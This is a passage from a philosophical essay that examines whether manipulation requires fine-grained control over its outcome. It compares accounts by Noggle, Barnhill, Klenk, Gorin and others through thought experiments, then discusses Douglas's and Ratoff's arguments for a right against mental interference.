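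In another of De Marco and Cyr's cases, a trainee neurosurgeon tries to turn a kind woman called Nelida into a murderer and succeeds by pure luck. When he tries again on other people, most die on the operating table, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses Sally will excuse Nelida too. It is also very hard to deny that the surgeon wronged Nelida, although he had almost no control over the outcome.

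The defender could say that the surgeon wronged Nelida by operating on her brain without permission, not by subjecting her will to his. But the psychologists did the same to Sally, so it isn't clear what their extra skill adds. The graded version of the control requirement allows that the skill adds something. The subjection argument works only if the skill makes a larger difference, because the argument implies that the surgeon didn't manipulate Nelida at all.

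Mele's comparison of Ernie and Bernie seems to support the manipulator-focused theories. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the usual way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible for what he does, or not responsible at all. Nothing bypassed Ernie's capacities, since he never had any other values, so the difference seems to be that he is part of Diana's plan. But Diana has both an aim and complete control, so the case doesn't show that control is what matters. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing theory has to accept something counterintuitive.

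In another of Mele's cases, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an urge for a snack, and he gives in about 5% of the time, which adds up to roughly nine extra snacks. Mele doesn't think that Carl's responsibility for eating them depends on whether the messages caused his urges or they arose in the ordinary way, which fits the idea that weaker control matters less. But Mele presents this as a case of mild manipulation, and it would be strange to deny that it is manipulation just because Carl usually resists.

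### The lecturer in the corner

If manipulation were wrong because it involves control, we would expect precise control over someone to be wrong, or at least troubling. In a 2003 article, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a psychology class that conditioned its behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room. He could stay there, but not while also getting approving looks from the students. She also mentions a philosophy student who got a well-known writer on free will to lecture in his direction by showing what he considered typically British signs of comprehension. Greenspan says that people could misuse such tricks, but that the tricks don't seem objectionable in themselves.

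Suppose the psychology students could have moved the professor to any spot they chose. They would have had both reliability and grain, and Greenspan is willing to say that the class is controlling him. This counts against the explanation behind the subjection argument, since the professor follows the students' wishes step by step and apparently nobody wrongs him. It doesn't refute the control requirement, which says only that control is necessary for manipulation.

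One reply is that the lecturer wasn't really subject to the students' will because he could have stayed where he was. But Ben could also have acted differently, by going on holiday. A better reply is that it hardly matters where a lecturer stands, whereas conditioning him to give the students higher marks would have wronged him or someone else. That is true, but the students would have the same control over him in both cases. The cases differ in how much is at stake and whether the influence is fair.

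Greenspan thinks that fairness is the main issue. She compares manipulation to price-fixing, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice. This is close to the idea of subjection, and she says that in serious cases it is reasonable to resent having your choices set up to serve someone else's ends. Yet she doesn't require the manipulator to succeed. She imagines an administrator who always asks for your agreement just before you have to teach, and who makes a show of urgency so that you will say yes without thinking. Eventually you catch on and stop agreeing. Greenspan thinks that if he still makes you somewhat agitated, he has violated your autonomy and, to that extent, manipulated you.

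A defender could say that the administrator still controls how agitated you feel. But he agitated you only to get your agreement, which he can no longer get. If control over any intermediate feeling is enough, almost anyone who affects you on purpose will meet the requirement.

### When control is complete

Most of these objections concern influencers who have less control than the argument requires. Complete control causes a different problem because, as Buss points out, manipulation doesn't take away the victim's ability to choose, and usually relies on it. Ana made her remark because Ben was going to decide for himself whether to go.

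Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a person under sufficiently direct control doesn't make a decision at all. In a thought experiment by Derk Pereboom, Professor Plum is about to consider whether to murder Ms White. Just before he starts, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that this guarantees he will decide to kill her. Pereboom thinks that Plum still acts as an agent, though not freely, while Buckareff thinks that Plum doesn't decide anything.

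Buckareff's argument relies on an older example by Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads your brain, sees what movement you intend to make, and produces the nerve impulses that bring it about. Your body moves as you intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist, so many philosophers deny that the movement is your own intentional action. Buckareff says Plum is in the same position. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide the process from there to the result they want.

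If this is right, the subjection argument has a problem with cases of extreme control. More control should mean more complete subjection, but the neuroscientists have so much control that Plum has no choice left for them to influence. Similarly, someone who takes hold of your arm and waves it hasn't manipulated you into waving.

The defender has a good answer, which is that a control requirement concerns how dependably the influencer gets the outcome they aim at, not how the outcome comes about, and people can be dependable because of the way they choose. For example, a woman whose brother can't resist a bet can get him to go for a run, cook dinner or phone their aunt by betting that he won't. Each time, he thinks about it, decides to prove her wrong and does. She has a great deal of control over what he does, and his agency is intact.

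Buckareff's own examples fit this answer. He imagines giving Plum an implant that replaces a damaged part of his brain and reliably enables him to make decisions. He doesn't think this undermines Plum's agency, because the device serves Plum's own decision-making and has no aims of its own. So the neuroscientists' direct intervention on behalf of their own aims, rather than reliability as such, destroys Plum's agency in the original case. Buckareff also limits his argument to direct manipulation, which leaves out remarks, bets and nearly everything else people ordinarily call manipulative.

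If control can work through a person's own choices, however, it may not distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. A doctor whose patients trust her may be as dependable an influence as the sister is. One difference is that an honest doctor can lead her patients only to treatments that the evidence supports, whereas the sister's bets work whether or not there is any reason to phone their aunt. Perhaps the best defence of the premise that subjection requires control is therefore that your will is subject to someone else's when your choices follow their aims instead of the reasons you have.

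But influence can stop people's choices from following reasons without making them follow anyone's aims. In the mayoral example, the disruptive influencer left people backing candidates at random. Defenders of the control requirement have to explain why those voters have less to complain about than the voters the precise influencer steered.

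## Definitions of manipulation that do not require control

"She manipulated him" seems to imply that she succeeded. It would be contradictory to say that Ana manipulated Ben into staying at home but he went on holiday anyway. "She acted manipulatively" doesn't imply success, since we can add that nothing came of it. Similarly, you can't convince someone who stays unconvinced, but you can lie to someone who doesn't believe you.

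Even if manipulating someone means succeeding, it doesn't follow that manipulation requires control. A single success is much less than control, as Frankie's lucky home run showed. We can conclude from "she manipulated him" only that her attempt worked this time.

Someone can manipulate you without achieving his final aim. Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and who spends those months earning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims. He then has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you later found the plan in the man's journal, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you all along. The case doesn't show that a manipulator can have no effect at all, however, because the man did win your trust.

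A defender of the control requirement might appeal instead to the physical sense of the word, which suggests skilful handling. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, mentions a violinist who expertly manipulates her violin, but also a government that manipulates its currency to keep it weak. A government can do that without being able to hit the exchange rate it wants.

### Attempts

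Joel Rudinow, who published one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation in 1978, defined attempted manipulation. In his final version, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you attempt to manipulate a person if and only if you try to influence their behaviour by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. The weakness need not exist, so a salesman who pours wine for a customer to cloud her judgement, not knowing that she never drinks, has attempted to manipulate her even though he had no chance of succeeding.

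*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) also defines manipulation as a kind of attempt. A person acts manipulatively by trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what we think we have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. In one example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some regret is appropriate, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her. By this definition, Paul has acted manipulatively whether or not Peter gets angry.

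The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer accepts for the target. Noggle compares this to lying. If you say something you believe to be false, you have lied, even if it turns out to be true. Likewise, if you try to lead someone astray, you have acted manipulatively, even if you are wrong about what would lead them astray. He adds that it makes little sense to prohibit people from acting manipulatively if they can't tell when they are doing it.

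That last point also counts against putting control into the definition. People usually know what they are trying to do to someone, but often have little idea how likely it is to work. The point isn't decisive, since we also have rules against dangerous driving even though drivers can misjudge how dangerous their driving is.

One of Noggle's examples of manipulation is an attempt that failed. Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. In the Gospels Christ refuses, and many Christians would say that Satan could not have succeeded.

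### Effects

Barnhill thinks that Noggle's account is nearly right, but that it defines attempted manipulation. "Manipulation is a success term", she writes, so to manipulate someone you must actually affect them, although for brevity she also labels attempts as manipulation in her list of examples. On her definition, a manipulator intentionally and directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the manipulator's ideals. The shortfall must also be of a kind that typically isn't in the person's interests, or probably isn't on this occasion. She adds this condition because of cases like an adviser telling a president that ruthless policies will get him re-elected. The president may become far too self-interested as a result, but the adviser has only given him information and advice.

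Barnhill's manipulator has to make someone fall short, but doesn't need to be able to do so dependably or to choose how. In one pair of her examples, the influencer with less control is the manipulator. She says you manipulate people if you bake cookies before showing them a house you are selling, so that the smell makes them more inclined to make an offer. But she says it isn't manipulation for a bakery worker to put fresh cookies in an open window to bring people in. Yet the baker probably has more power over whether a passer-by buys a cookie than the seller has over whether a visitor buys the house. Barnhill's explanation is that an enticing smell is an acceptable motive for buying cookies but not for buying a house. Some people may doubt one of these verdicts, but it is hard to imagine anyone reversing both.

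Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, also restates Noggle's 1996 account in terms of effects. In this version, the target's attitudes must end up further from what the influencer considers ideal than they otherwise would have been. Even a slight change is enough, such as one the smell of cookies might cause.

In his 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the mistake can be a faulty state of mind, such as Othello's unfounded suspicion, or a choice that goes against the target's own better judgement. The second kind covers pressure, as when a parent buys a new phone to stop the nagging but still thinks it is a bad idea. The account does not require that the influencer could produce the same mistake again, or a different one on request.

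Gorin's own 2018 definition of manipulation is "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". Like Mills, Gorin thinks manipulators choose which reasons to give based on their effect, but he points out that good reasons can serve this purpose too. He imagines a presidential candidate who cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. She campaigns on whatever other policies are popular in the polls and argues for them persuasively. Once in office, she pushes through environmental measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were the right ones.

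This definition includes only one of the two conditions that the best defence of the subjection argument required. It requires that the influence fail to follow reasons, but not that your choices follow anyone's aims.

On Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition, a manipulator intentionally interferes with your efforts to respond to your reasons, in order to make you fall short. You may fall short by not doing what you have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator must actually interfere, but he only has to intend that you fall short. So although Renzo's talk of using another person's agency sounds like control, a manipulator could meet the definition without getting what he wants.

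### Recklessness, hidden motives and indifference

Most of these definitions require some intention to lead the target astray. Marcia Baron argues that this requirement is too strong. In a 2014 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she says it's enough to aim to get the other person to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it. You needn't even be aware of this aim. For example, a man who wants his sister to lend him money might bring up their late father, her promotion and his bad back without considering whether this is a fair way to ask. He isn't trying to make her reason badly, but he doesn't mind if she does. He meets Baron's condition whether or not he gets the loan, because it concerns his aim and his carelessness.

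Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who, in Joan's view, don't pay her enough attention. As Manne tells it, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious aim can deny that Joan is manipulative. But if Manne is right, the presents would be manipulative even if the relatives felt delighted rather than guilty, because Joan would still have been trying, in some sense, to make them feel bad.

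Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation by two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method will reveal to that person any reasons they have to do, think or feel it. Klenk calls this careless influence, though a manipulator can be very careful about everything else. In another article he compares manipulators to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true.

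Klenk defines manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. He argues for starting with the influencer by criticizing Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence and count it as successful only if the target doesn't notice. Suppose a car salesman invites a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model, and the buyer recognizes the tactic. On their view, no manipulation has taken place. Klenk finds this implausible because whether the salesman acts manipulatively should depend on what the salesman does, not on how the buyer reacts. It would be especially odd for the manipulation to disappear because the buyer saw through him by luck.

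A similar argument applies to control. How reliably a salesman succeeds depends partly on how gullible his customers are. If acting manipulatively required control, the same pitch, made with the same intentions, could be manipulative in one town and not in the next. But this argument only concerns whether the salesman acts manipulatively. Whether a buyer has fallen victim to manipulation does depend on how he reacts, so control might still matter there.

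### Four cases

Four invented cases show how much these accounts disagree about outcomes.

In the case of the failed flatterer, a consultant tells a client that only someone with his vision could see the promise in a project she knows is worthless. The compliment bores him, and he turns her down.

In the case of the lucky flatterer, the same consultant flatters a different client. This client normally throws flatterers out of his office, but he has just come from a humiliating board meeting and is so grateful for the praise that he signs.

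A schemer knows that his neighbour's wife goes to secret piano lessons on Thursdays. He keeps mentioning her absences to the neighbour, hoping to make him jealous enough to cause a scene. The neighbour instead concludes that she is seeing doctors and hiding a fatal illness, and is overcome with grief.

In a final example, a car dealer offers every visitor compliments, coffee, a true story about his children's school fees, and the fuel consumption figures. He tells no lies, and he doesn't care which of these works as long as people buy. About one visitor in twenty buys a car, including a woman who does so because she feels sorry for him.

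The table shows what each account seems to imply. Manne offers an example instead of a general test, so she has no row.

| Account | What it describes | Failed flatterer | Lucky flatterer | Schemer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rudinow | Attempting to manipulate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Noggle, 1996 | Acting manipulatively | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Klenk | Acting manipulatively | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
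| Baron | The manipulator's state of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barnhill | Manipulating | No | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Noggle, 2025 | Manipulating | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Renzo | Manipulating | No | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Gorin, 2018 | Manipulating | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lucky flatterer is the most important case for the control requirement. She succeeded because of a board meeting she knew nothing about, and on any other day the client would have turned her away. Every account still counts her as a manipulator, because her luck does not make her fail any of their conditions.

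The accounts disagree about the failed flatterer because some define manipulation by what the manipulator tries to do and others by what happens to the target. Whether she manipulates the client on Gorin's definition depends on whether a "process of influence" can leave someone unchanged, which is unclear. If she had inflated the client's opinion of himself before he turned her down, that might be enough to count as manipulation on Barnhill's account and on Noggle's 2025 account. So even on the accounts that require an effect, a manipulator doesn't have to get what she wants.

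The schemer does affect his neighbour, but not in the way he intended. The neighbour's grief rests on a false belief, so the neighbour has made a mistake, as Noggle's 2025 account requires, and fallen short of an ideal, as Barnhill's definition requires. But Barnhill's manipulator makes someone fall short intentionally, and the schemer intended a different shortfall, so it's unclear whether he fits the definition. It's also unclear whether he fits Renzo's, because he deliberately interfered with his neighbour's thinking, but the particular error was the neighbour's own. In ordinary English, "He manipulated his neighbour into grief" sounds wrong, because what follows "into" is normally what the manipulator was after, while "he manipulated his neighbour" sounds much better. If the shorter sentence is true, manipulation doesn't require fine-grained control, since the schemer didn't get even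 the one result he wanted.

The dealer is difficult for a different reason. Noggle requires an attempt to move people away from what the influencer considers ideal for them, and the dealer may have no opinion about what is ideal for his customers. Werner discusses two more extreme characters. Maria, borrowed from Barnhill, is a narcissist who has no view about what is ideal for other people. Egon, Werner's own example, thinks that other people are in their ideal state when they are serving his interests. Egon can deceive people and play on their emotions without trying to move them away from what he considers ideal for them, so Noggle's account implies that he never manipulates anyone. Werner finds this puzzling because Egon treats people purely as instruments.

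Barnhill's draft definition has the same difficulty with the dealer, because it also refers to the manipulator's ideals. Her published 2014 definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions ideals without saying whose, so it would probably include him. Renzo's definition may exclude him because he doesn't set out to make customers choose badly. He would have been just as pleased if the fuel figures had sold the car. Klenk's definition includes him because of this indifference to whether his methods show customers why they should buy.

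These doubts don't come from the dealer having very little control over any particular customer. Even if he sold cars to nineteen visitors in twenty, it would still be unclear whether he was trying to lead them astray.

### Hopeless efforts

The accounts that require no effect seem too broad. Suppose a man reads that yellow ties make people obedient and wears one to his pay review. He wants his manager to give him a rise because of the tie, which he knows is no reason to give him one. By Noggle's 1996 definition, and by Klenk's, he has acted manipulatively, even though the tie does nothing. A critic could object that people worry about manipulation because it works, and that any definition that counts both this man and Iago as manipulative misses this.

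The best reply is that these are manipulative acts that fail. A child with chocolate round her mouth who says she hasn't touched the cake has lied, though she deceives nobody, so lying doesn't require a reasonable chance of being believed. English has separate words for lying and deceiving, but "manipulate" can mean either the attempt or the success, which makes the verdict on the tie sound stranger than it is. The man acted manipulatively but didn't manipulate his manager. Noggle deliberately took acting manipulatively as the basic notion, and Klenk says that his definition needs a companion account of what happens to the target.

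On this reply, manipulating someone, as opposed to trying to, requires an effect. A defender of control might then say that the influencer must be able to produce that effect reliably. But this would mean that the lucky flatterer didn't manipulate her client, even though she got him to sign a bad contract by playing on his vanity, as she had planned. If he found out, he would have the same complaint against her as the victim of a flatterer who never fails.

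Success alone isn't quite enough, however. Suppose the consultant's perfume had made the client dizzy, and he had signed the contract thinking it was a receipt. She would have got the signature she wanted while trying to manipulate him, but she wouldn't have manipulated him into signing. The flattery has to bring about the result in roughly the way she intended. The lucky flatterer meets this condition too, because it concerns how her words led to the signature on this occasion, not how reliably they would do so on others. The condition is easy to confuse with control because skilled manipulators usually meet it.

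Klenk's definition also includes a lot of successful influence. He accepts that it makes very many economic transactions manipulative, because sellers often don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He replies that manipulation isn't bad by definition, so a manipulative sale isn't necessarily wrong. This is consistent, but in ordinary usage the word "manipulative" is usually a criticism. Adding a control requirement wouldn't bring the definition much closer to that usage, because it would exclude an incompetent salesman who preys on lonely customers but still include a popular baker whose window display brings people in every morning.

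### Does aiming to be effective bring control back?

Klenk doesn't mention control in his definition, but he may rely on it elsewhere. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says that manipulators choose a method because it's an effective way to get what they want. If their methods must be effective, manipulation requires at least some reliability.

But choosing a method for its effectiveness doesn't make it effective. The man in the yellow tie chose it because he thought it would work. Someone who buys a lottery ticket aims to win and uses the only means there is, but has no control over the draw. It may be impossible to aim at something you are certain can't happen, in which case manipulators must at least believe they have a chance, but that belief can be wrong.

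Klenk tests for manipulation by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if the one they used hadn't revealed reasons to the target. Suppose a doctor shows a patient the trial results for a drug. An honest doctor would have looked for another explanation if the patient couldn't follow the results. A manipulative doctor would have used them anyway, as long as they got the patient to take the drug. This test is about what the influencer would do, so it doesn't measure control, which depends on whether the patient would have chosen differently if the doctor had wanted a different choice. In a footnote to his 2021 article, Klenk says that the relevant counterfactuals aren't about whether the influence is effective.

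Klenk does say, however, that people who manipulate unintentionally are "skilful or effective in getting others to do what they want", which, taken literally, would require them to be fairly reliable. The remark isn't part of his definition, but effectiveness might matter more in these cases because, when someone has no conscious aim, we need some other ground for saying that they are aiming at anything. The same problem arises with algorithms. If Joan sent bigger presents to the relatives who neglected her most, and stopped once they looked ashamed and started to ring her, that would be good evidence that the presents were meant to cause guilt, because her behaviour would depend on the effects she seemed to be having.

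People who adjust what they do in this way often get better at it, so an unconscious manipulator may well gain some control, but she might not. Joan might mistake her relatives' polite embarrassment for guilt, adjust her presents accordingly for thirty years, and never make anyone feel guilty. She would still be aiming at guilt, as much as someone without a conscious aim can be.

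## Rights against interference with the mind

An influence can wrong someone without fitting any of these definitions of manipulation. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas 2024) gives the example of a neuroscientist who secretly uses brain stimulation to alter your beliefs. On Noggle's account, she manipulates you only if the result is false, irrational or faulty in some other way. If she gave you a true and sensible belief, she wouldn't have manipulated you, but you would still have a serious complaint. If that complaint doesn't depend on manipulation, it may not depend on control either.

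Douglas thinks she infringes a right against mental interference, much as someone who injects you without your consent infringes a right against interference with your body. He uses "right" to mean only that other people owe you a duty not to treat you in a certain way. Strong enough reasons can outweigh the duty, so infringing the right isn't always wrong overall. *Protecting Minds* defends the right with two arguments, one from intuitions about cases and one from self-ownership.

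### The gloomy housemate

The first argument starts with an act that seems wrong, then changes the case to rule out one explanation of the wrong after another. Your housemate Lucien has been a little gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he is asleep, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. His mood lifts for a week and, as you foresaw, there are no other effects. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien, even though you have probably done him good.

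The lack of a chance to refuse can't fully explain why interfering with someone's mind wrongs them. If you compliment a stranger on his outfit, you change his state of mind without asking him first, but you don't wrong him. A right to refuse something seems to depend on a deeper right not to have it done to you, so we still need to know what that deeper right is.

Reduced control over his own mood doesn't seem to fully explain why it is wrong to stimulate Lucien's brain. (This is the target's control, not the influencer's.) Douglas supposes that a brain tumour causes Lucien's gloom and that Lucien can do nothing about it. Stimulating his brain then takes away no control, but it still seems wrong.

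Another possibility is that you made his mood less independent by making it the product of someone else's interference. In the next version, a barista has been spiking Lucien's coffee with a drug that makes him gloomy. What you did still seems wrong, even though his mood was already entirely the product of interference and you only made it less gloomy.

You might still have interfered with his thinking, since a more cheerful Lucien might decide to take up a hobby or change his career. To rule this out, Douglas supposes that the barista's drug affects only Lucien's dreams, in which he watches clouds and feels gloomy. The dreams contain no words or story, and he never remembers them. Your electrodes make them slightly less unpleasant and change nothing in his waking life. Douglas thinks you still wrong him, "at least mildly".

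The remaining right that could explain the wrong is the right against bodily interference, since you put electrodes on Lucien's scalp. Douglas agrees that you infringed this right, but asks us to imagine a procedure that changes Lucien's brain by a similar amount without affecting his mind. That procedure seems less intrusive. If it is, the change to his mind must account for some of the wrong in the original case, and a right against mental interference would explain that part.

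Douglas uses the example of a clay statue to argue that a right over the body may not fully protect the mind, even though changing someone's mind involves changing their brain. Slightly reshaping the statue's face may infringe a right over the statue but not a right over the clay. Similarly, a tiny change to someone's brain could make a large difference to their mind.

The weakness of this argument is that the intuitions get fainter as the cases get stranger. Someone who thinks the dream procedure is wrong only because it uses electrodes has no further wrong to explain. Ratoff (2024), in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, defends a similar right with a more vivid comparison. In one case, someone points a magnetic device at an opponent of vaccination sleeping in an airport and gives him a desire to be vaccinated against Covid-19. In the other, someone uses the device on a sleeper's stomach to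 cause a bowel movement. Ratoff thinks that both acts violate the right to bodily autonomy equally, but that the first is worse.

Most people would probably agree with him. But the first victim also gets an injection he had decided against, which might explain the difference without appealing to a right over the mind. Douglas's case avoids this problem because nothing further happens to Lucien after his dream, but the intuition it produces is weaker.

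### Does interference require control?

Douglas considers whether you wrong Lucien by controlling his mind. He takes control to require an ability to determine the state of something "relatively finely and reliably", which is close to what control means in this report. He then supposes that the brain stimulation often fails, and that when it works, it sometimes reduces gloom a lot and sometimes only a little. Douglas says that if you used it on Lucien and it happened to work, you wouldn't be controlling his gloominess, but what you did would be just as wrong.

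He says the same about influences that are hard to avoid. Suppose Lucien knew about your plan and could have stopped you by locking his bedroom door, but never got round to it. You would have wronged him just as much. Douglas therefore rejects both things people mean by "controlling" influence: that the influencer can steer it and that the target can't easily resist it.

The hit-and-miss procedure is a direct counterexample to the moral version of the control requirement, which holds that influence without control wrongs nobody. It doesn't affect the conceptual version, which is about manipulation. If Douglas is right that the procedure's unreliability doesn't lessen the wrong, it also counts against the graded version, which holds that less control makes the wrong less serious. That part of his verdict is less certain, because although the unreliable procedure clearly wrongs Lucien, it is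 less clear that it wrongs him exactly as much as a reliable one would.

Another difficulty is that the electrodes infringe Lucien's right over his body however well they work, and this may be influencing our reaction. In another of Douglas's cases, which has no electrodes, you play a buzzing sound while Lucien sleeps. He associates the sound with good news he recently received while a lamp was buzzing, so it makes his dream happier. Suppose this worked only one night in five. If playing the sound is wrong at all, it's hard to see why it would be less wrong on a night when it worked than using a method that worked every night. But the intuition that it is wrong is weaker without the electrodes, and Douglas is more tentative about this case.

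### Owning a mind

The argument from self-ownership, as Douglas outlines it, is that we own ourselves, so we own our minds, and owning our minds gives us a right against interference with them. This argument doesn't rely on Lucien.

The first step is the most controversial. Libertarians have used self-ownership to argue that taxing people's earnings is like forcing them to work, and anyone who rejects that conclusion may be wary of the premise. The second step is easier to accept, since it would be odd to own yourself but not your mind. The last is plausible as a general claim about property, but it leaves open what counts as interference. Owning a garden gives you a right to keep people out of it, but not to stop them looking at it or to keep out the smell of their cooking. Similarly, self-ownership could give you a right over your mind but leave open whether a catchy jingle infringes it.

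If the argument works, however, it doesn't support the claim that manipulation requires control over its outcome. Someone who walks across your field without permission is trespassing, whether or not they can control which plants they flatten. We don't normally ask how precisely someone can affect a thing before deciding whether they had a right to touch it.

### What the right covers

In the 2024 article, Douglas gives only a sufficient condition for mental interference. Someone interferes with your mind if they alter your mental states by purely physical means, such as an electric current or a drug, with no mental process in between. He accepts that this is too narrow, because the buzzing sound works through a mental association and still seems to be interference.

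In the book, Douglas argues for a broader account, in which the right protects us against actions that significantly alter our mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the alteration. We can waive the right by consenting, as a patient does when he agrees in advance to a calming injection if he becomes delirious. We may also forfeit it.

An example from the article shows most clearly what it means for a process to be insensitive to reasons. You can get someone to believe that it will rain by pointing at dark clouds or by stimulating the right part of her brain with electrodes. Pointing wouldn't have worked if the sky had been clear, so it influences her mind without interfering with it. The electrodes would have worked just as well under a clear sky.

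In *New Book*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post about *Protecting Minds*, Douglas gives two examples that involve no brain stimulation. In one, a video platform uses subliminal images to make people feel good about certain products. In the other, a game designer uses loot boxes to strengthen players' desire to keep playing. He says both "likely" infringe the right.

The subliminal images alter viewers' feelings about a product, and would do so just as well if the product were useless. Viewers can't consent to images they don't know are there. The main question is whether the change is significant. A slightly warmer feeling about a brand of shampoo probably isn't significant, but a lasting craving for cigarettes would be. If the images changed nothing in a particular viewer's mind, the platform wouldn't have interfered with it.

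Consent is a bigger problem with loot boxes, because players know that they are opening them. The boxes condition players through occasional prizes, which strengthen the desire to play and can keep doing so after the player stops enjoying the game. Someone who agrees to buy a box with unknown contents hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company condition their desires, but a player who understands the technique and enjoys the suspense may well have agreed to both. The designer also needs very little control over any individual player. She may not know which players will become hooked, and her boxes may strengthen only one desire.

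### How much change is significant?

The article says only that trivial interferences may not infringe the right. If I wave my hand near your arm and make the hairs quiver, I have interfered with your body, but not enough to matter. Douglas assumes a similar threshold applies to minds.

In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short piece for a book blog, Douglas (2026) explains that the size of an interference may depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because many others depend on it, as with your belief that the scientific method is a reliable guide to the truth. It can also be important because you identify with it or care about it. Your attachment to a friend who died long ago might matter a great deal to you even if it has little effect on the rest of your mental life. Douglas compares this to privacy, where a breach may be more serious if the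 information is more sensitive.

He is unsure whether knock-on effects count toward the size of an interference. Suppose I slip a drug into your coffee that makes you less gloomy, and partly as a result you develop a passion for model trains. The size of the interference depends on how important your gloom was, and perhaps also on how important the passion is.

Influencers usually have much less control over the knock-on effects than over the first change. I might know that the drug will cheer you up, but I could hardly have known about the trains. If knock-on effects count, how badly I have wronged you depends partly on events I couldn't have controlled. If they don't, the wrong is easier to assess, but we have to ignore effects that may matter far more to you than a week of better moods.

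### A drug with unpredictable effects

Suppose Marta puts a pill in her flatmate Owen's tea without telling him. The pill makes some people elated, some tearful and some irritable for a few days, and nobody can predict which effect it will have. Marta has no preference and just wants to see what happens. Owen drinks the tea and is irritable for a few days.

Marta had no control over which mood the pill gave Owen, but she clearly wronged him. The pill altered his mood by purely physical means and without his consent, and three days of irritability isn't trivial. The pill would have made him irritable whether or not he had anything to be irritable about. So Marta's act meets both the condition in the article and the broader one in the book.

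Owen's complaint is partly about his body, since Marta got him to swallow a drug. But he would have had less to complain about if the pill had changed his body in similar ways without affecting his mood. The rest of his complaint is about what happened to his mind.

A supporter of the control requirement could point out that Marta did control whether Owen's mood was disturbed, because she could have left the pill in its packet. This is on-off control, like the friend's control in the stove trick. But if being able to leave someone alone is enough, the requirement excludes very little, because anyone who deliberately does something that reliably affects you meets it.

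A careless shove involves not even this much control. Suppose a man running for a train knocks you over without looking. He has wronged you wherever you land, even though he didn't choose where you fell or mean to push you at all. The mental equivalent would be for Marta to leave her pills loose in a sugar bowl she shares with Owen. She seems to have wronged him too, though less seriously than if she had done it on purpose.

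Douglas's stated conditions support this verdict. Neither the sufficient condition in the article nor the description of the right in the book's abstract requires the influencer to intend or foresee the resulting mental state. Douglas also says explicitly in the article that the wrong remains without control. But in every version of the Lucien case, you are deliberately trying to improve his mood, so these cases can't show that intention is irrelevant.

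The conditions might even be too broad. Suppose a pharmacist gives Owen the pills because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle. She was not careless, but she has altered his mood by purely physical means, so she meets the sufficient condition for interference. Perhaps she infringed his right blamelessly, as you might by stepping on someone's foot in the dark. Others would say that only the manufacturer wronged him. This disagreement is about fault, and it doesn't depend on how precisely the pharmacist could have chosen his mood.

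Having more control could even make an influencer less worrying. If someone had to drug Owen, he might prefer a kind friend who could choose his mood over Marta, who was gambling with it, but he would presumably prefer Marta over an enemy who could choose it. How someone would use their control seems to matter at least as much as how much they have.

### Thinking in the light of reasons

Ratoff defines the right to mental autonomy as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. On this view, the only fully permissible ways to try to influence someone's thinking are those that seek to engage their rational faculties. The right protects people against non-consensual brain surgery and subliminal messages, as well as against advertising and nudges that give no reasons.

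Like Douglas's right, this one doesn't depend on how reliable or precise the influence is. An advertisement that plays a cheerful song over pictures of a car gives no reason to buy the car, whether it persuades one viewer in two or one in two thousand. A doctor who explains the evidence to her patient engages his reason, even if she can predict exactly what he will decide.

The two rights may differ in whether they protect Lucien's dreams. Lucien isn't forming attitudes in light of reasons while he watches imaginary clouds, so it isn't obvious how a right to form attitudes that way could explain why changing the dream wrongs him. Douglas uses the case to reject a closely related proposal, that we have a right only against interference with rational thought. Anyone with only a weak intuition that changing the dream wrongs Lucien could reasonably prefer Ratoff's right, which makes it clearer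 why minds need special protection. But Ratoff's right seems to cover more of ordinary life, since people constantly try to influence one another without giving reasons.

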